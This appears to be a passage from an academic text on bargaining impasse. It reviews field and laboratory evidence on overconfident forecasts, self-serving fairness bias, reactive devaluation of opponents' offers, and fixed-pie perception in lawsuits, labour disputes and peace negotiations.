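The best way to test whether wrong forecasts cause impasse is to correct them in randomly chosen cases and see whether more of those cases settle. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2024), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, did this with live cases in Mexico City's labour court and found that giving the parties a prediction for their own case nearly doubled settlement rates.

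In the working paper behind the article, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) describe a court that receives more than 35,000 cases a year and finishes fewer than 30,000. Nearly all come from dismissed workers who say their employer did not pay them severance, which by law is at least 90 days' wages. About 55% of the cases settle. Cases that end in a judgment take 2.4 years on average, and workers who win often can't collect the money.

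Before the hearings, the researchers asked both sides how likely they were to win. In the first phase, the workers' side put its chances at 79% on average and the firms' lawyers put theirs at 68%. These add up to 147%, which clearly shows mutual optimism. In the second phase, the total was 120%. Workers who had not yet filed a case put their chances at 89%. A statistical model trained on finished cases estimated the worker's chances at 41% in the first phase and 33% in the second.

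Impatience helps explain why more than half of the cases settle even though the two sides' beliefs are so far apart. The median worker in the survey discounted future money at 50% a year, so a payment 2.4 years away was worth only 38% of its face value. If such a worker expects a 79% chance of winning 100,000 pesos, waiting for judgment is worth about 30,000 pesos to them. A firm that expects a 32% chance of having to pay, and discounts at 10% a year, would pay up to about 25,000 pesos to settle, plus whatever it would otherwise spend on the case. The two sides may therefore be close to a deal, and a small change in beliefs could be enough to produce one.

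The researchers used records of finished cases to build a calculator that took facts from the worker's initial claim, such as wage, working hours, years at the firm and type of lawyer. In the first phase, it produced a single sheet showing the worker's minimum legal entitlement, the probability of each possible outcome and the average payment for each. A member of the research team spent about five minutes explaining the sheet to whoever attended the hearing. The control group had their hearings as usual.

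The first phase began in March 2016 and covered cases at any stage in one section of the court. About 6% of the control cases settled on the day of the hearing, and the predictions raised that rate by about 5 percentage points, or 75%. The second phase covered first hearings in five sections of the court. The rate rose 3.9 points from a base of 16%, which was not quite statistically significant by itself.

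The predictions raised same-day settlements only when the worker was present, which was the case at 18% of hearings. At those hearings, the settlement rate rose by 15.5 percentage points from 19% in the first phase, and by 14.1 points from 27% in the second. When only the lawyer was present, the effect was close to zero.

Workers who attend a hearing may differ from those who stay away, perhaps because they are keener to settle. The court assigns hearing times at random, and workers were more likely to come to the earliest and latest hearings, so the researchers could use the time of the hearing to correct for who attended. The results barely changed. About 42 months later, when nearly 90% of the cases had ended, the settlement rate was still 11 percentage points higher if the worker had seen the prediction, compared with 13 on the day of the hearing. The predictions had therefore produced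 settlements that would not otherwise have happened. There was still no effect when the worker had been absent.

In a third phase, the researchers gave predictions to dismissed workers who had come to the court for information but had not yet hired a lawyer. Two months later, 39% of the control group had settled, and the predictions raised this by 6.4 percentage points.

In another test, litigants received a leaflet that encouraged them to settle and told them about the court's free conciliators, but gave no prediction. The leaflet had no effect, so the predictions probably mattered because of their content rather than the attention litigants received.

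The extra settlements mostly replaced cases that the worker would have lost in court. They seem to have helped the typical worker, though the average amount that workers received did not change significantly. Workers who had seen the prediction did gain on a measure that gives more weight to small payments. In the third phase, workers who had received a prediction were also less likely to report trouble paying bills or buying food.

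The experiment is strong evidence that better forecasts lead to more settlements, but weaker evidence that they do so by reducing overconfidence. Workers in the third phase lowered their estimated chance of winning by only 6 points after seeing the prediction, so they remained far too optimistic. A small change may have been enough, or the sheet may have worked in another way, for example by showing workers what a normal settlement looked like. The two sides can't simply have adopted the predicted amount, because only 29% of settlements in the treated group were within 25% of it, compared with 24% in the control group. Firms also received predictions in the first two phases, so the extra settlements may partly reflect a change in what firms were willing to pay.

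### Do lawyers prevent settlements?

Sadka and colleagues conclude that private lawyers did not pass the predictions on to their clients. Among workers with private lawyers, the predictions raised the same-day settlement rate by 19 percentage points if the worker was present. They had no significant effect among workers with public lawyers, although that group was much smaller.

Public lawyers at the court earn a fixed wage and charge their clients nothing. Private lawyers usually charge about 2,000 pesos ($100) to file a case and take 30% of what the worker recovers. They claimed 86% more than public lawyers in similar cases but recovered no more. After fees, about 40% of the cases filed by private lawyers left the worker with a loss. Many workers had chosen their lawyer with little information, and 38% had found theirs on the pavement outside the court.

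A lawyer who gets a share of the winnings has a reason to win as much as possible, but not to settle when the client would want to. Suppose a firm offers 30,000 pesos now, and going to trial gives a 40% chance of 150,000 pesos in two years. The worker keeps 70% and the lawyer gets 30%. If the worker discounts at 50% a year, settling is better for the worker, because the offer is worth 21,000 pesos and waiting is worth about 18,700. If the lawyer discounts at 10% a year, waiting is better for the lawyer, because it is worth about 14,900 pesos and the offer is worth 9,000.

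Risk increases the difference, because the worker has one case, while the median lawyer in the survey had more than 30 and could expect wins to make up for losses. Lawyers also have many hearings in the same building, so one more takes them little extra time. A lawyer who also pays for the trial, like the one in the first section, may instead prefer to settle too early. Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin have argued that lawyers who meet each other repeatedly may cooperate when their clients would not. How lawyers affect settlement therefore depends on how clients pay them and who pays if the case continues.

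Overconfidence, as well as self-interest, could explain why lawyers ignored the predictions. In the first phase, workers' lawyers were as overconfident as the workers about both the chance of winning and the amount. A lawyer who sincerely thought a prediction too pessimistic would have had no reason to pass it on. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they did not observe what lawyers told their clients.

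### Overconfidence in the laboratory

Colzani and Santos-Pinto tested the effect of overconfidence by creating it experimentally. They randomly gave 190 people at the University of Lausanne either an easy or a hard general knowledge quiz. People tend to think they did better than others on an easy quiz, because they forget that it was easy for everyone, and worse than others on a hard one.

The researchers then paired people who had taken the same quiz. Pairs whose average rank was in the top half of their group had 39 Swiss francs to divide, and the other pairs had 20. Each person learned which of the two had done better, but not by how much. Each pair had ten minutes to agree on a division by exchanging proposals over a computer, and got nothing if they failed.

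After the easy quiz, 15% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 4% after the hard one. All the failures after the easy quiz came from pairs with 20 francs to divide, and 28% of those pairs failed. Every pair with 39 francs reached a deal, most of them by splitting the money equally.

These percentages come from seven failures among 47 pairs after the easy quiz and two among 48 after the hard one. Nine failures are too few to measure the effect precisely, but other results show how overconfidence might have led to them. People who had taken the easy quiz disagreed more about what division would be fair. Pairs with 39 francs started far apart but made concessions, while pairs with 20 francs started closer together but conceded little. People may have inferred from the smaller sum that their pair had done badly, and someone who feels sure of having done well may blame the other person.

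Overconfidence here seems to have changed how much of the money people thought they deserved. It can't have made them expect too much from a trial, as it does in a lawsuit, because there was no trial and everyone knew that failing to agree would leave them with nothing.

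## Does a biased sense of fairness cause impasse?

The Lausanne experiment suggests that people can fail to agree because they differ over what each of them deserves, even when there is no court ruling to be optimistic about. One source of such differences is self-serving bias, the unintentional tendency to judge whatever favours one's own side as fair or likely. A selfish negotiator knowingly wants more than a fair share, a bluffing one asks for more than they would really accept, and an overconfident one misjudges a fact, such as the chance of winning a lawsuit. A negotiator with a self-serving sense of fairness may have all the facts right and still sincerely believe that the fair terms are the ones that suit them.

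Like the poker players in the first section, people with this bias reach an impasse only if they would rather lose money than accept terms they consider unfair. In the first section's lawsuit, suppose both sides put the plaintiff's chances at 50%, but the plaintiff thinks $55,000 is fair and the defendant thinks $45,000 is. If neither will accept less favorable terms, they can't settle, even though they agree about the odds. If each will accept terms $5,000 worse than what they consider fair, they can settle at $50,000.

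### What do seven and ten hours of work deserve?

The psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis published the first direct test of this bias in 1979. They asked people to imagine that they and someone else had worked on the same task, one for seven hours and the other for ten, and that the seven-hour worker had been paid $25. On average, people who imagined working ten hours thought they should get $35.24, while people who imagined working seven hours thought the other person should get $30.29.

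Each answer has a reasonable rule behind it. At the same hourly rate, ten hours would earn $35.71, almost exactly what the ten-hour workers gave themselves. Equal pay for the job would be $25, and the seven-hour workers' average was about halfway between the two. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports Messick and Sentis's suggestion that people who do less work tend to favour equal pay, while those who do more tend to favour pay in proportion to effort.

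These answers had no financial consequences. In an earlier experiment by Van Avermaet, people filled in a questionnaire and learned how long another person had worked on it and how many sections that person had completed. Each then received $7 in change and an envelope addressed to the other person, with instructions to keep their share and send the rest. Those who had done more by both measures kept $4.68. By the same standard, those who had done less by both measures would have kept $2.32, but they kept $3.33. As Thompson and Loewenstein point out, nobody had told them to take a fair share, so some may have knowingly taken too much. To separate bias from selfishness, researchers have to ask people what is fair in a setting where lying would gain them nothing.

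### The motorcycle accident

Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, built such a test around a real Texas lawsuit. Jones, a motorcyclist, is suing Johnson, a motorist who hit him from behind at an intersection with poor sight lines, for $100,000. No witness saw the collision. Johnson admits to drinking earlier that day, but the evidence conflicts on whether it affected his driving. Jones may have been careless too, and under Texas law he gets nothing if he was more to blame than Johnson. His claim for pain and suffering looks too large for his medical records. According to Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, the researchers wanted a case with plenty of arguments on both sides because they expected bias to be more likely than in a simple case.

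Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, and Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe the procedure in the 1995 version of the experiment. A plaintiff and a defendant read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knows the other has the same pages. They are told that a judge has read the file and decided how much the plaintiff should receive, but not the amount. Before they bargain, each writes down a best guess of the award and the settlement they think a neutral third party would consider fair. The other player never sees these answers, so there is no reason to exaggerate. A guess within $5,000 of the award earns a dollar, but the researchers could not pay for accuracy on the fairness question because it has no correct answer.

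The two then have 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement face to face. Every five minutes, each submits an offer. If the offers overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. Otherwise, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees and the talks continue. If the sixth round fails, the judge's award takes effect. The defendant starts with $10 in real money, and every $10,000 in the case is worth $1.

The hidden award was $30,560. Stark and Milyavsky say an expert in civil litigation chose it, while Landeo says a real judge did. The researchers were comparing the two sides' answers with each other, so it mattered little whether the award was right.

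In 1993, 160 students took part. Plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award were $14,527 higher than defendants' guesses, and the settlement they called fair was $17,709 higher, which are large differences for a case worth about $30,000. Everyone had the same file and roles were assigned at random, so the differences came from the role. Pairs who were further apart took longer to settle and failed to settle more often.

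*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a later run with 49 pairs, in which the link between bias and impasse was strong. The plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that did not. About half of the pairs had first listed the weaknesses in their own case, and nearly all of those settled.

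Such a link doesn't show that biased beliefs cause impasse, and Autor notes that the early results had another possible explanation. A combative person, for example, might both name an extreme figure and bargain stubbornly, without the first causing the second.

### Learning one's side before or after reading the file

Babcock and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested whether a biased sense of fairness causes impasse by changing when people learned which side they were on. One group learned this before reading the case file. The other group read the file, guessed the award and named a fair settlement, and learned their side only just before bargaining. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read a file in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

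Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them late. The first group also took longer to reach a deal. Their guesses and their ideas of a fair settlement differed significantly by role, while the other group wrote theirs before they had a side to favour. Pairs were randomly assigned to learn their roles early or late, so combative people should have been equally common in both groups. Autor adds that once the analysis accounts for differences in perceptions, the timing no longer seems to matter, which is what we would expect if timing works by changing what people believe.

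Unlike the early group, however, the late group had both read the file as neutrals and committed themselves in writing to a neutral estimate, so we can't tell which of the two kept them from an impasse. The stakes were also small, since the award was worth $3.06. People may give up a dollar or two for the sake of fairness more readily than they would give up their savings.

### Fairness or forecasts?

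The accident experiments measured what each player expected the judge to award and what they considered fair, two beliefs that tend to move together. A pair could fail to settle because each player expects too much from the judge, which is the mutual optimism discussed in the previous section, or because each refuses terms that seem unfair.

The legal fees help to separate the two explanations. A pair that never settles pays $50,000 in total, so if neither player minds risk, the settlement range is empty at the start only when their guesses are more than $50,000 apart. The average gap in 1993 was less than a third of that. But fees already paid can't be recovered, and the amount a settlement can still save falls by $10,000 with every failed round, to $20,000 in the fourth round, $10,000 in the fifth and nothing in the sixth. A pair whose guesses are $14,527 apart could profitably settle in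 any of the first four rounds but not in the last two. Wrong forecasts can therefore explain why talks fail at the end, but not why the players let the earlier opportunities pass. They may have been refusing offers that seemed unfair, or hoping that the other side would give way.

Stark and Milyavsky tried to separate the two beliefs by dropping the neutral third party from the fairness question and asking what would be fair "irrespective of the judge's award". They gave the file to 468 students at twelve American law schools, who acted as lawyers for one side instead of as the parties. They also raised all the sums by half and offered ten prizes of $50 or $100 for the best guesses of the award. The table shows how far the figures from the plaintiffs' side exceeded those from the defendants' side, both in the 1993 results and among the students who received no instructions meant to reduce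 bias.

| Study | Hidden award | Gap in predicted award | Gap in fair settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993 | $30,560 | $14,527 (0.42 standard deviations) | $17,709 (0.53) |
| Stark and Milyavsky, 2019 | $45,840 | $8,172 (0.24) | $16,351 (0.49) |

Relative to the spread of individual answers, the fairness gap was almost as large as in 1993, but the prediction gap was little more than half its 1993 size and only marginally significant. So the law students seem to have been better at predicting a judge's decision than at setting aside their client's interests when judging fairness. The new wording may have contributed, because a question about what "you" consider fair invites a more personal answer than one about a neutral third party. The study did not follow the students' negotiations, so it can't show whether the fairness gap led to impasse.

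The students also filled in a questionnaire that measures how strongly people prefer a definite answer to an ambiguous one. Those with a stronger preference were more biased. Only the 11% or so with the lowest scores showed no significant bias about fairness.

### Strikes in a game without a judge

Thompson and Loewenstein had already run two experiments without a court, so the players had no award to be optimistic about. In the first, 42 business students in pairs played the union and the management of a small steel firm, and negotiated a wage by exchanging written offers. Each exchange counted as a day, and a strike began if they had not agreed after two days. Every dollar on the wage above $10 was worth $4 million to the union and cost management $5 million. The cost of a strike rose each day, reaching $595,000 for the union and $1,435,000 for management after seven days.

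Before bargaining, the students privately wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair wage. The union side said $10.61 on average and management said $10.46. The strikes lasted 7.4 days on average. The 15-cent difference was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. A seven-day strike cost the union about as much as the difference was worth to it, and cost management nearly twice as much.

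Strikes lasted about 1.4 days longer for every 10 cents by which a pair disagreed about what wage was fair. This doesn't show that the disagreement was the main cause of strikes, because the fitted line predicts a 5.4-day strike even for a pair that agreed exactly on the fair wage. The students were competing for grades with others in the same role, which may have encouraged hard bargaining whatever they thought was fair.

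In the second experiment, 90 pairs played a teachers' union and a school board negotiating a salary between $24,000 and $26,000. Both players could see what every salary was worth to the other side and what a strike would cost that side, so neither had private information about the payoffs. Only four pairs avoided a strike, and the average strike lasted 9.9 days. Among the pairs asked before bargaining what salary would be fair, the teachers' figure was $355 higher than the board's.

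The size of this gap predicted the length of the strike fairly well (a correlation of 0.5). Among pairs who gave their opinion only after bargaining, the gap was about half as large and had almost no relation to the length of the strike. The beliefs people held before bargaining seem to be the ones that mattered. As in the first experiment, though, most of the delay had other causes, since the fitted line gives a strike of 8.3 days even for pairs who agreed about fairness.

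### How the bias arises

People may be biased in what they notice, what they remember or how much weight they give each argument. Hastorf and Cantril found an example of the first in a 1954 study, when they showed Princeton and Dartmouth students a film of a rough football game between their two teams. The Princeton students saw the Dartmouth team commit more than twice as many fouls as their own, while the Dartmouth students counted about the same number on each side.

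Thompson and Loewenstein thought misperception was an unlikely explanation for their steel case, because the written information was unambiguous. In their teachers' experiment, some pairs read a page of background on the dispute before bargaining. It included events that favoured each side, such as larger classes for the teachers and more generous tuition payments for the board. Afterwards, the players remembered an average of 4.2 facts that favoured their own side and 3.5 that favoured the other, but they did not rate the facts on their own side as more important. Players with more one-sided memories tended to have a more one-sided idea of a fair salary, although the link was weak for the teachers.

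The accident experiments suggest that bias affects how people weigh arguments as well as what they remember. After bargaining, players rated how important a judge would find each of 16 arguments, eight for the plaintiff and eight for the defendant. Players on each side thought their own arguments would count for more, and Landeo reports that the difference was larger when they had known their role before reading the case. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people evaluate the evidence selectively. An ambiguous case file contains enough true statements to support either side, so people can do this without inventing anything.

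These results may be compatible. In the teachers' experiment, people rated only the facts they remembered. If they had dismissed some of the other side's facts as unimportant when they first read them, those facts would have been harder to recall later. Thompson and Loewenstein raise this possibility and call their evidence on the mechanism inconclusive.

The bias also affects people who have no money in the dispute. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2013) describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which participants read the evidence after a judge had supposedly decided the case, then gave their own verdicts. The side they had been assigned influenced their verdicts, and their view of the evidence shifted to support that side. Engel and Glockner had students act as prosecutors or defence lawyers and offered €100 for an accurate prediction of the ruling. The money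 did not reduce the bias, which suggests that the students were not just being careless. Eigen and Listokin found that first-year law students randomly assigned to one side of a practice appeal believed on average that their side had the better case.

If people choose among arguments in this way, more information could make a dispute worse. In the teachers' experiment, some pairs read a background page that earlier readers had judged neutral. Union players who read it thought a salary of $25,273 was fair, compared with $25,122 for those who did not. The page did not significantly change the board's view. Only 22% of the pairs who read it settled on the obvious even split of $25,000, compared with 43% of the others, but their strikes did not last longer.

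Something similar happened in the laboratory bargaining described earlier, in which players disagreed over whether to equalise points or money. In a 1982 version by Roth and Murnighan, more pairs failed to agree when the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes and could therefore argue for equal money. These experiments suggest that giving people more information can create another standard of fairness for them to disagree about, even though the private-information account implies that it should help them settle.

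### Does the effect hold up?

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Pairs who knew their roles before reading the file again settled less often than those who learned them afterwards, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses explain the data, favoured the hypothesis that when people learned their roles had no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless call the replication successful. They attribute the smaller effect to the tighter control of a laboratory, and the Bayesian result to the effect being smaller.

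This kind of analysis can favour no effect even when a small one exists. Suppose the original experiment found a difference of 22 percentage points and the new one finds 5. An analysis that compares how well the new data fit no effect and the original effect will favour no effect, because 5 is closer to 0 than to 22. The true difference could still be 5 points, but the data can't exclude zero either. A result in the expected direction is weak support by itself, since chance alone would produce one about half the time.

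Hippel and Hoeppner also found that the way people weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the effect of knowing one's role. This fits the proposed mechanism, but it is a statistical inference, because nobody can randomly assign people to weigh arguments in a biased way. If participants rated the arguments after bargaining, as participants did in the 1995 study, a failed negotiation might have led them to rate their own side's arguments more highly.

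The original 22-point difference is therefore probably too large an estimate of the effect. The setting may also matter. The 1995 pairs argued face to face, which could have given each player more chance to rehearse their own arguments and resent the other's. This is a guess, but if it is right, the bias is a less general explanation of impasse than the first results suggested. The evidence that people judge fairness in favour of their own side is stronger than the evidence that this stops them from settling. Law students at twelve schools showed a fairness gap of about the original size, but the 1995 experiment remains the main evidence that changing the bias changes the number of impasses.

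Evidence for a related bias has held up less well. Di Tella and colleagues reported in 2015 that people distort their beliefs about how generous others are, which gives them an excuse to be less generous themselves. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar experiment with a larger sample and did not find this. If anything, beliefs leaned the other way. After comparing the results with two other replication efforts, Verrina concludes that self-serving beliefs about other people in strategic settings are hard to capture and sensitive to the details of an experiment. This doesn't directly contradict the accident experiments, where the bias concerns what a party deserves, not how other people behave, and the file contains arguments for both sides. But it suggests caution about assuming that people will believe whatever is convenient.

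### Teachers and school boards in Pennsylvania

Real negotiators also choose among standards of fairness. When a teachers' union and a school board negotiate over pay, both usually refer to salaries in comparable districts, but no rule defines which districts are comparable. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, expected each side to choose districts that helped its case. They surveyed the presidents of school boards and teachers' unions across Pennsylvania, asked them to list the districts comparable to their own, and combined the answers with records of pay and contract negotiations.

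Teachers earned more in the districts that the unions listed than in those that the boards listed, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. If the districts on the union's list pay $52,000 on average and those on the board's list pay $50,000, each side can sincerely say that it is asking only for the going rate. Each will see the other's proposal as a departure from that rate.

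Unlike the laboratory experiments, the study involved experienced negotiators and real salaries. Landeo treats it as evidence that experience does not remove the bias. But Autor lists several reasons for caution, the first being that the answers may have been strategic. The researchers promised to keep the answers confidential, which gave people less reason to exaggerate. A union president might still have copied the list the union used in its last negotiation, whether or not they believed in it. The study would then have measured bargaining positions instead of beliefs.

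The link with strikes is harder to interpret, because nobody assigned the lists at random. A union and a board with a history of hostility might choose different districts and also have more strikes. A strike could also harden each side's view of which neighbours are comparable. When a district has both rich and poor neighbours, the two sides have more room to choose different comparisons, but they may also be less certain about what the district can afford, and the private-information account predicts more strikes then too. Unlike the 1995 experiment, the study can't show how many strikes the two sides would have avoided if they had started from the same list.

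## Do people reject good offers because of who makes them?

A union may refuse a pay offer that meets its own standard of fairness because the school board proposed it. Researchers usually test for this effect, called reactive devaluation, by attributing the same terms to different proposers and comparing people's ratings. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger began this work at Stanford University in the 1980s.

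### The arms plan and the campus dispute

In 1986 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed eliminating nuclear weapons by 2000. The proposal helped lead to a summit with President Reagan that October, according to the Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*. Ross and Stillinger told passers-by in the United States about a plan for deep nuclear cuts on both sides, and varied what they said about its author.

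| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan favoured the US or treated both sides equally |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Gorbachev | 44% |

Naming Reagan instead of the analysts raised the figure by 10 points, while naming Gorbachev lowered it by 36, so most of the difference came from distrust of the opponent rather than loyalty to the president.

*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes the other early study, which used a live dispute. Students wanted Stanford to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The researchers described two compromises. In one, the university would immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police and military. In the other, it would sell all its shares in companies doing business in South Africa after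 two years if apartheid remained in place.

Students were less likely to see a plan as the bigger concession when they read that the university was about to choose it. Among students who had no hint of what the university would do, 69% thought the immediate partial sale was the bigger concession, compared with 85% of those who read that the university was about to choose the two-year deadline and 40% of those who read that it was about to choose the partial sale.

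*Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (Malhotra and Ginges, 2010) cites later studies from other settings, which found that people judged a proposal more harshly after the other side had offered it than before, even when that side was not an opponent.

### Peace plans in Israel and Colombia

Passers-by with no say in arms control lose nothing by being suspicious. But in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) studied people who lived with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan less favourably if they thought the Palestinians had written it. In another of their studies, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side.

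People can also judge an offer more harshly when it comes from a domestic opponent. Jewish hawks, who oppose territorial concessions, thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not.

A larger test took place in Colombia, where the government was negotiating an end to a fifty-year war with the FARC guerrillas. *Could Colombia's Peace Process Still Be Derailed?*, by Matanock and Garbiras Díaz, describes a 2015 survey of 1,390 people in the areas the war had hurt most, about a proposal to give those areas more seats in the lower house of Congress. Support was 44.4% when the question described the proposal only as part of the peace process, and 31% when it included the FARC's endorsement. If half the respondents saw each version, the margin of error on this 13-point drop is about 5 points either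 way. The respondents would have gained representation from the proposal, and on average they supported the peace process as a whole, but their trust in the FARC averaged 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

In October 2016 Colombian voters rejected the peace agreement by less than half a percentage point. *Considering concessions*, the journal article based on the experiment, suggests that this was partly because rebel-backed provisions were unpopular. The vote was so close that many things could have decided it. Matanock and Garcia Sanchez (2017) emphasise the split among political leaders, including former president Álvaro Uribe's campaign against the deal, and find that support fell as the split widened. The impasse was short, since the government and the FARC revised the agreement and Congress approved it before the end of the year.

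In three large experiments on reactive devaluation and two other biases in foreign policy, groups were about as biased as individuals (*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, 2022). Governments usually consider offers in groups, so colleagues may not correct each other's suspicions.

### When suspicion is sensible

Opponents usually choose an offer because it suits them. Malhotra and Ginges point out that people who aren't sure what a proposal is worth can reasonably consider who supports it.

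Suppose a firm proposes a complicated new pension plan, and the union can't work out whether it would leave each worker $1,000 a year better or worse off. If an independent adviser had proposed the plan, the two outcomes might be equally likely. But suppose the firm would propose every plan that left workers worse off and only one in four of those that left them better off, perhaps to avoid a strike. Then the chance that the proposed plan is good for workers is 20% rather than 50%, and its average value to each worker is a loss of $600 a year rather than zero.

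The union is right to think less of the plan because the firm proposed it, and if the union can only accept or refuse, it should refuse. One time in five, it will then turn down a plan that both sides would have preferred to a strike.

The value of a cash offer is obvious, but an opponent's offer can still change what a party expects to get without a deal. In the first section's example of private information, careful defendants would pay at most $30,000 to settle and careless ones up to $90,000. A plaintiff who knows only that half of the defendants are careless expects a trial to bring in $40,000 after costs. If a defendant offers $50,000, the plaintiff can infer that this defendant was careless, so the plaintiff now expects $70,000 from a trial and should refuse. To an observer this would look like contrariness, because the plaintiff would have accepted $50,000 before the defendant offered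 it. The two can still settle for between $70,000 and $90,000, so in this case suspicion raises the price without ruling out a deal.

The Stanford result has a similar explanation. A university choosing between two compromises probably picks the one in which it gives up less. If students judged a concession by how much the university gave up, they were right to give a lower rating to whichever plan it chose.

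### Can an experiment tell bias from inference?

People may devalue an opponent's offer because they judge its worth partly by who made it, or because they dislike accepting an opponent's terms. Knowing exactly what the offer is worth should eliminate only the first effect.

Malhotra and Ginges cite Maoz and colleagues as evidence that devaluation occurs even when a proposal has little or no ambiguity. But readers can usually learn something from who wrote a peace plan, since they also have to guess whether the author will keep to its terms. Garbiras-Díaz, García-Sánchez and Matanock studied how political endorsements affect Colombians' attitudes to peace policies, and found that additional information about the policies made little difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that people rely on endorsements because they lack details, though the information may not have covered what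 worried people most, such as what the FARC would do with new political power.

Experiments with small sums of money can remove any uncertainty about what an offer is worth. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In 1995 Sally Blount told some players that the other player had chosen the division, and others that a neutral person or a random device had chosen it. People accepted smaller shares from the random device than from a player who stood to gain. However, they may have been punishing a greedy choice, which is different from rejecting a reasonable compromise because an opponent suggested it.

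*Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) gives another psychological explanation. It finds that an economic recommendation persuades people less if the speaker also disagrees with them on a moral question. In its model, listeners become less willing to take the recommended action because they come to see it as something the other group does, not because they infer something about the terms or want to punish anyone. This association should be much weaker when different people make the moral statement and the recommendation. The study concerns advice, but researchers could test offers the same way.

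To separate the explanations fully, an experiment would need a fair offer with known payoffs, real stakes, and a random draw that decides whether the opponent or chance selects the offer. None of these studies has all three. They show that the source of an offer matters, but not how much of the effect is a mistake. They also mostly measure opinions about proposals, and a lower opinion of a proposal leads to an impasse only if the person comes to value it less than what they expect without a deal.

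### Assuming that the other side wants the opposite

Congressman Floyd Spence opposed nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union, arguing that "if it is in their best interests, it cannot be in our best interest". This is fixed-pie perception, the assumption that whatever one side gains the other must lose. The assumption is correct when only a price is in dispute, as in most of the haggling described earlier, but often wrong when there are several issues.

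Suppose an employer and a job candidate have to agree on a salary and a start date. Both want the candidate to start in June, and each month's delay costs the candidate $1,000 and the employer $1,500. But each assumes the other wants October. Neither mentions June, for fear of having to concede on salary to get it, and both see August as a sensible compromise.

| Start date | Least the candidate would accept | Most the employer would pay | Settlement range |
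|---|---|---|---|
| June | $64,000 | $68,000 | $64,000 to $68,000 |
| August | $66,000 | $65,000 | none |
| October | $68,000 | $62,000 | none |

If they insist on August, they won't reach a deal, although a June start would leave them $4,000 to share. If the candidate would take $60,000 to start in August, they would probably reach a deal, but starting in August instead of June would cost them a combined $5,000. The same misunderstanding can cause an impasse or only a worse deal, depending on how much room for agreement the other issues leave.

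Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie (1990) asked people in simulated negotiations what they thought the other side wanted. Most began by assuming that its interests were directly opposed to their own. Some learned otherwise, usually early in the talks, while others still held the mistaken belief at the end. People with more accurate beliefs earned more. Researchers still measure such beliefs in much the same way. In *KODIS* (2025), a collection of dispute dialogues from many countries, participants rank three issues by importance and then guess how their partner ranked them. The distance between the guess and the partner's real ranking measures how well they understood the other side.

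In 1996, Thompson and Dennis Hrebec combined the results of 32 experiments. People failed to notice a shared interest about half the time, and about a fifth of the time they agreed on an outcome that was worse for both than another available one. So the best-documented harm is poor agreements, not broken-off talks. Impasses may be more common outside the laboratory, because experimenters usually write exercises in which many possible deals are better than no deal.

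Carsten De Dreu, Sander Koole and Wolfgang Steinel (2000) tested whether negotiators would look more carefully if they had to account for their reasoning. Those told that they would have to justify how they had negotiated gave up fixed-pie beliefs more readily and reached agreements that used more of the available gains. Accountable negotiators also revised their beliefs more in a second experiment, where everyone received the same information about the other side, so asking more questions can't be the whole explanation. This suggests that negotiators often have the evidence they need and do not use it. The study measured the quality of agreements, so it doesn't show that accountability prevents impasse.

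### Does the other side's approval put people off?

Malhotra and Ginges tested fixed-pie thinking in a real conflict by changing what people were told to assume about the other side's opinion of the Geneva Accords, a plan for a two-state solution that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations had negotiated in 2003. In 2006 interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis and asked them to imagine either that polls showed most Israelis, and most Palestinians, supporting or opposing the plan, or that no information was available. Respondents then said whether they would vote for it.

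| | Most Palestinians support | No Palestinian poll | Most Palestinians oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Israelis support | 59% | 58% | 54% |
| No Israeli poll | 49% | 55% | 49% |
| Most Israelis oppose | 36% | 30% | 52% |

Israelis were about as likely to vote for the plan when most Palestinians supported it (48%) as when most opposed it (52%), a difference well within the margin of error. If they had assumed that a deal the Palestinians liked must be bad for Israel, support should have been clearly lower in the first case. The opinion of other Israelis mattered more, since 57% would vote for the plan when most Israelis supported it and 39% when most opposed it.

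Malhotra and Ginges argue that people also want an agreement that will last, and that a deal only one side likes may collapse. Support was 55% when the two polls matched and 46% when they did not, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Respondents also thought the plan more likely to succeed when the polls matched. The argument would explain the 52% in the bottom right-hand corner, where both peoples dislike the deal.

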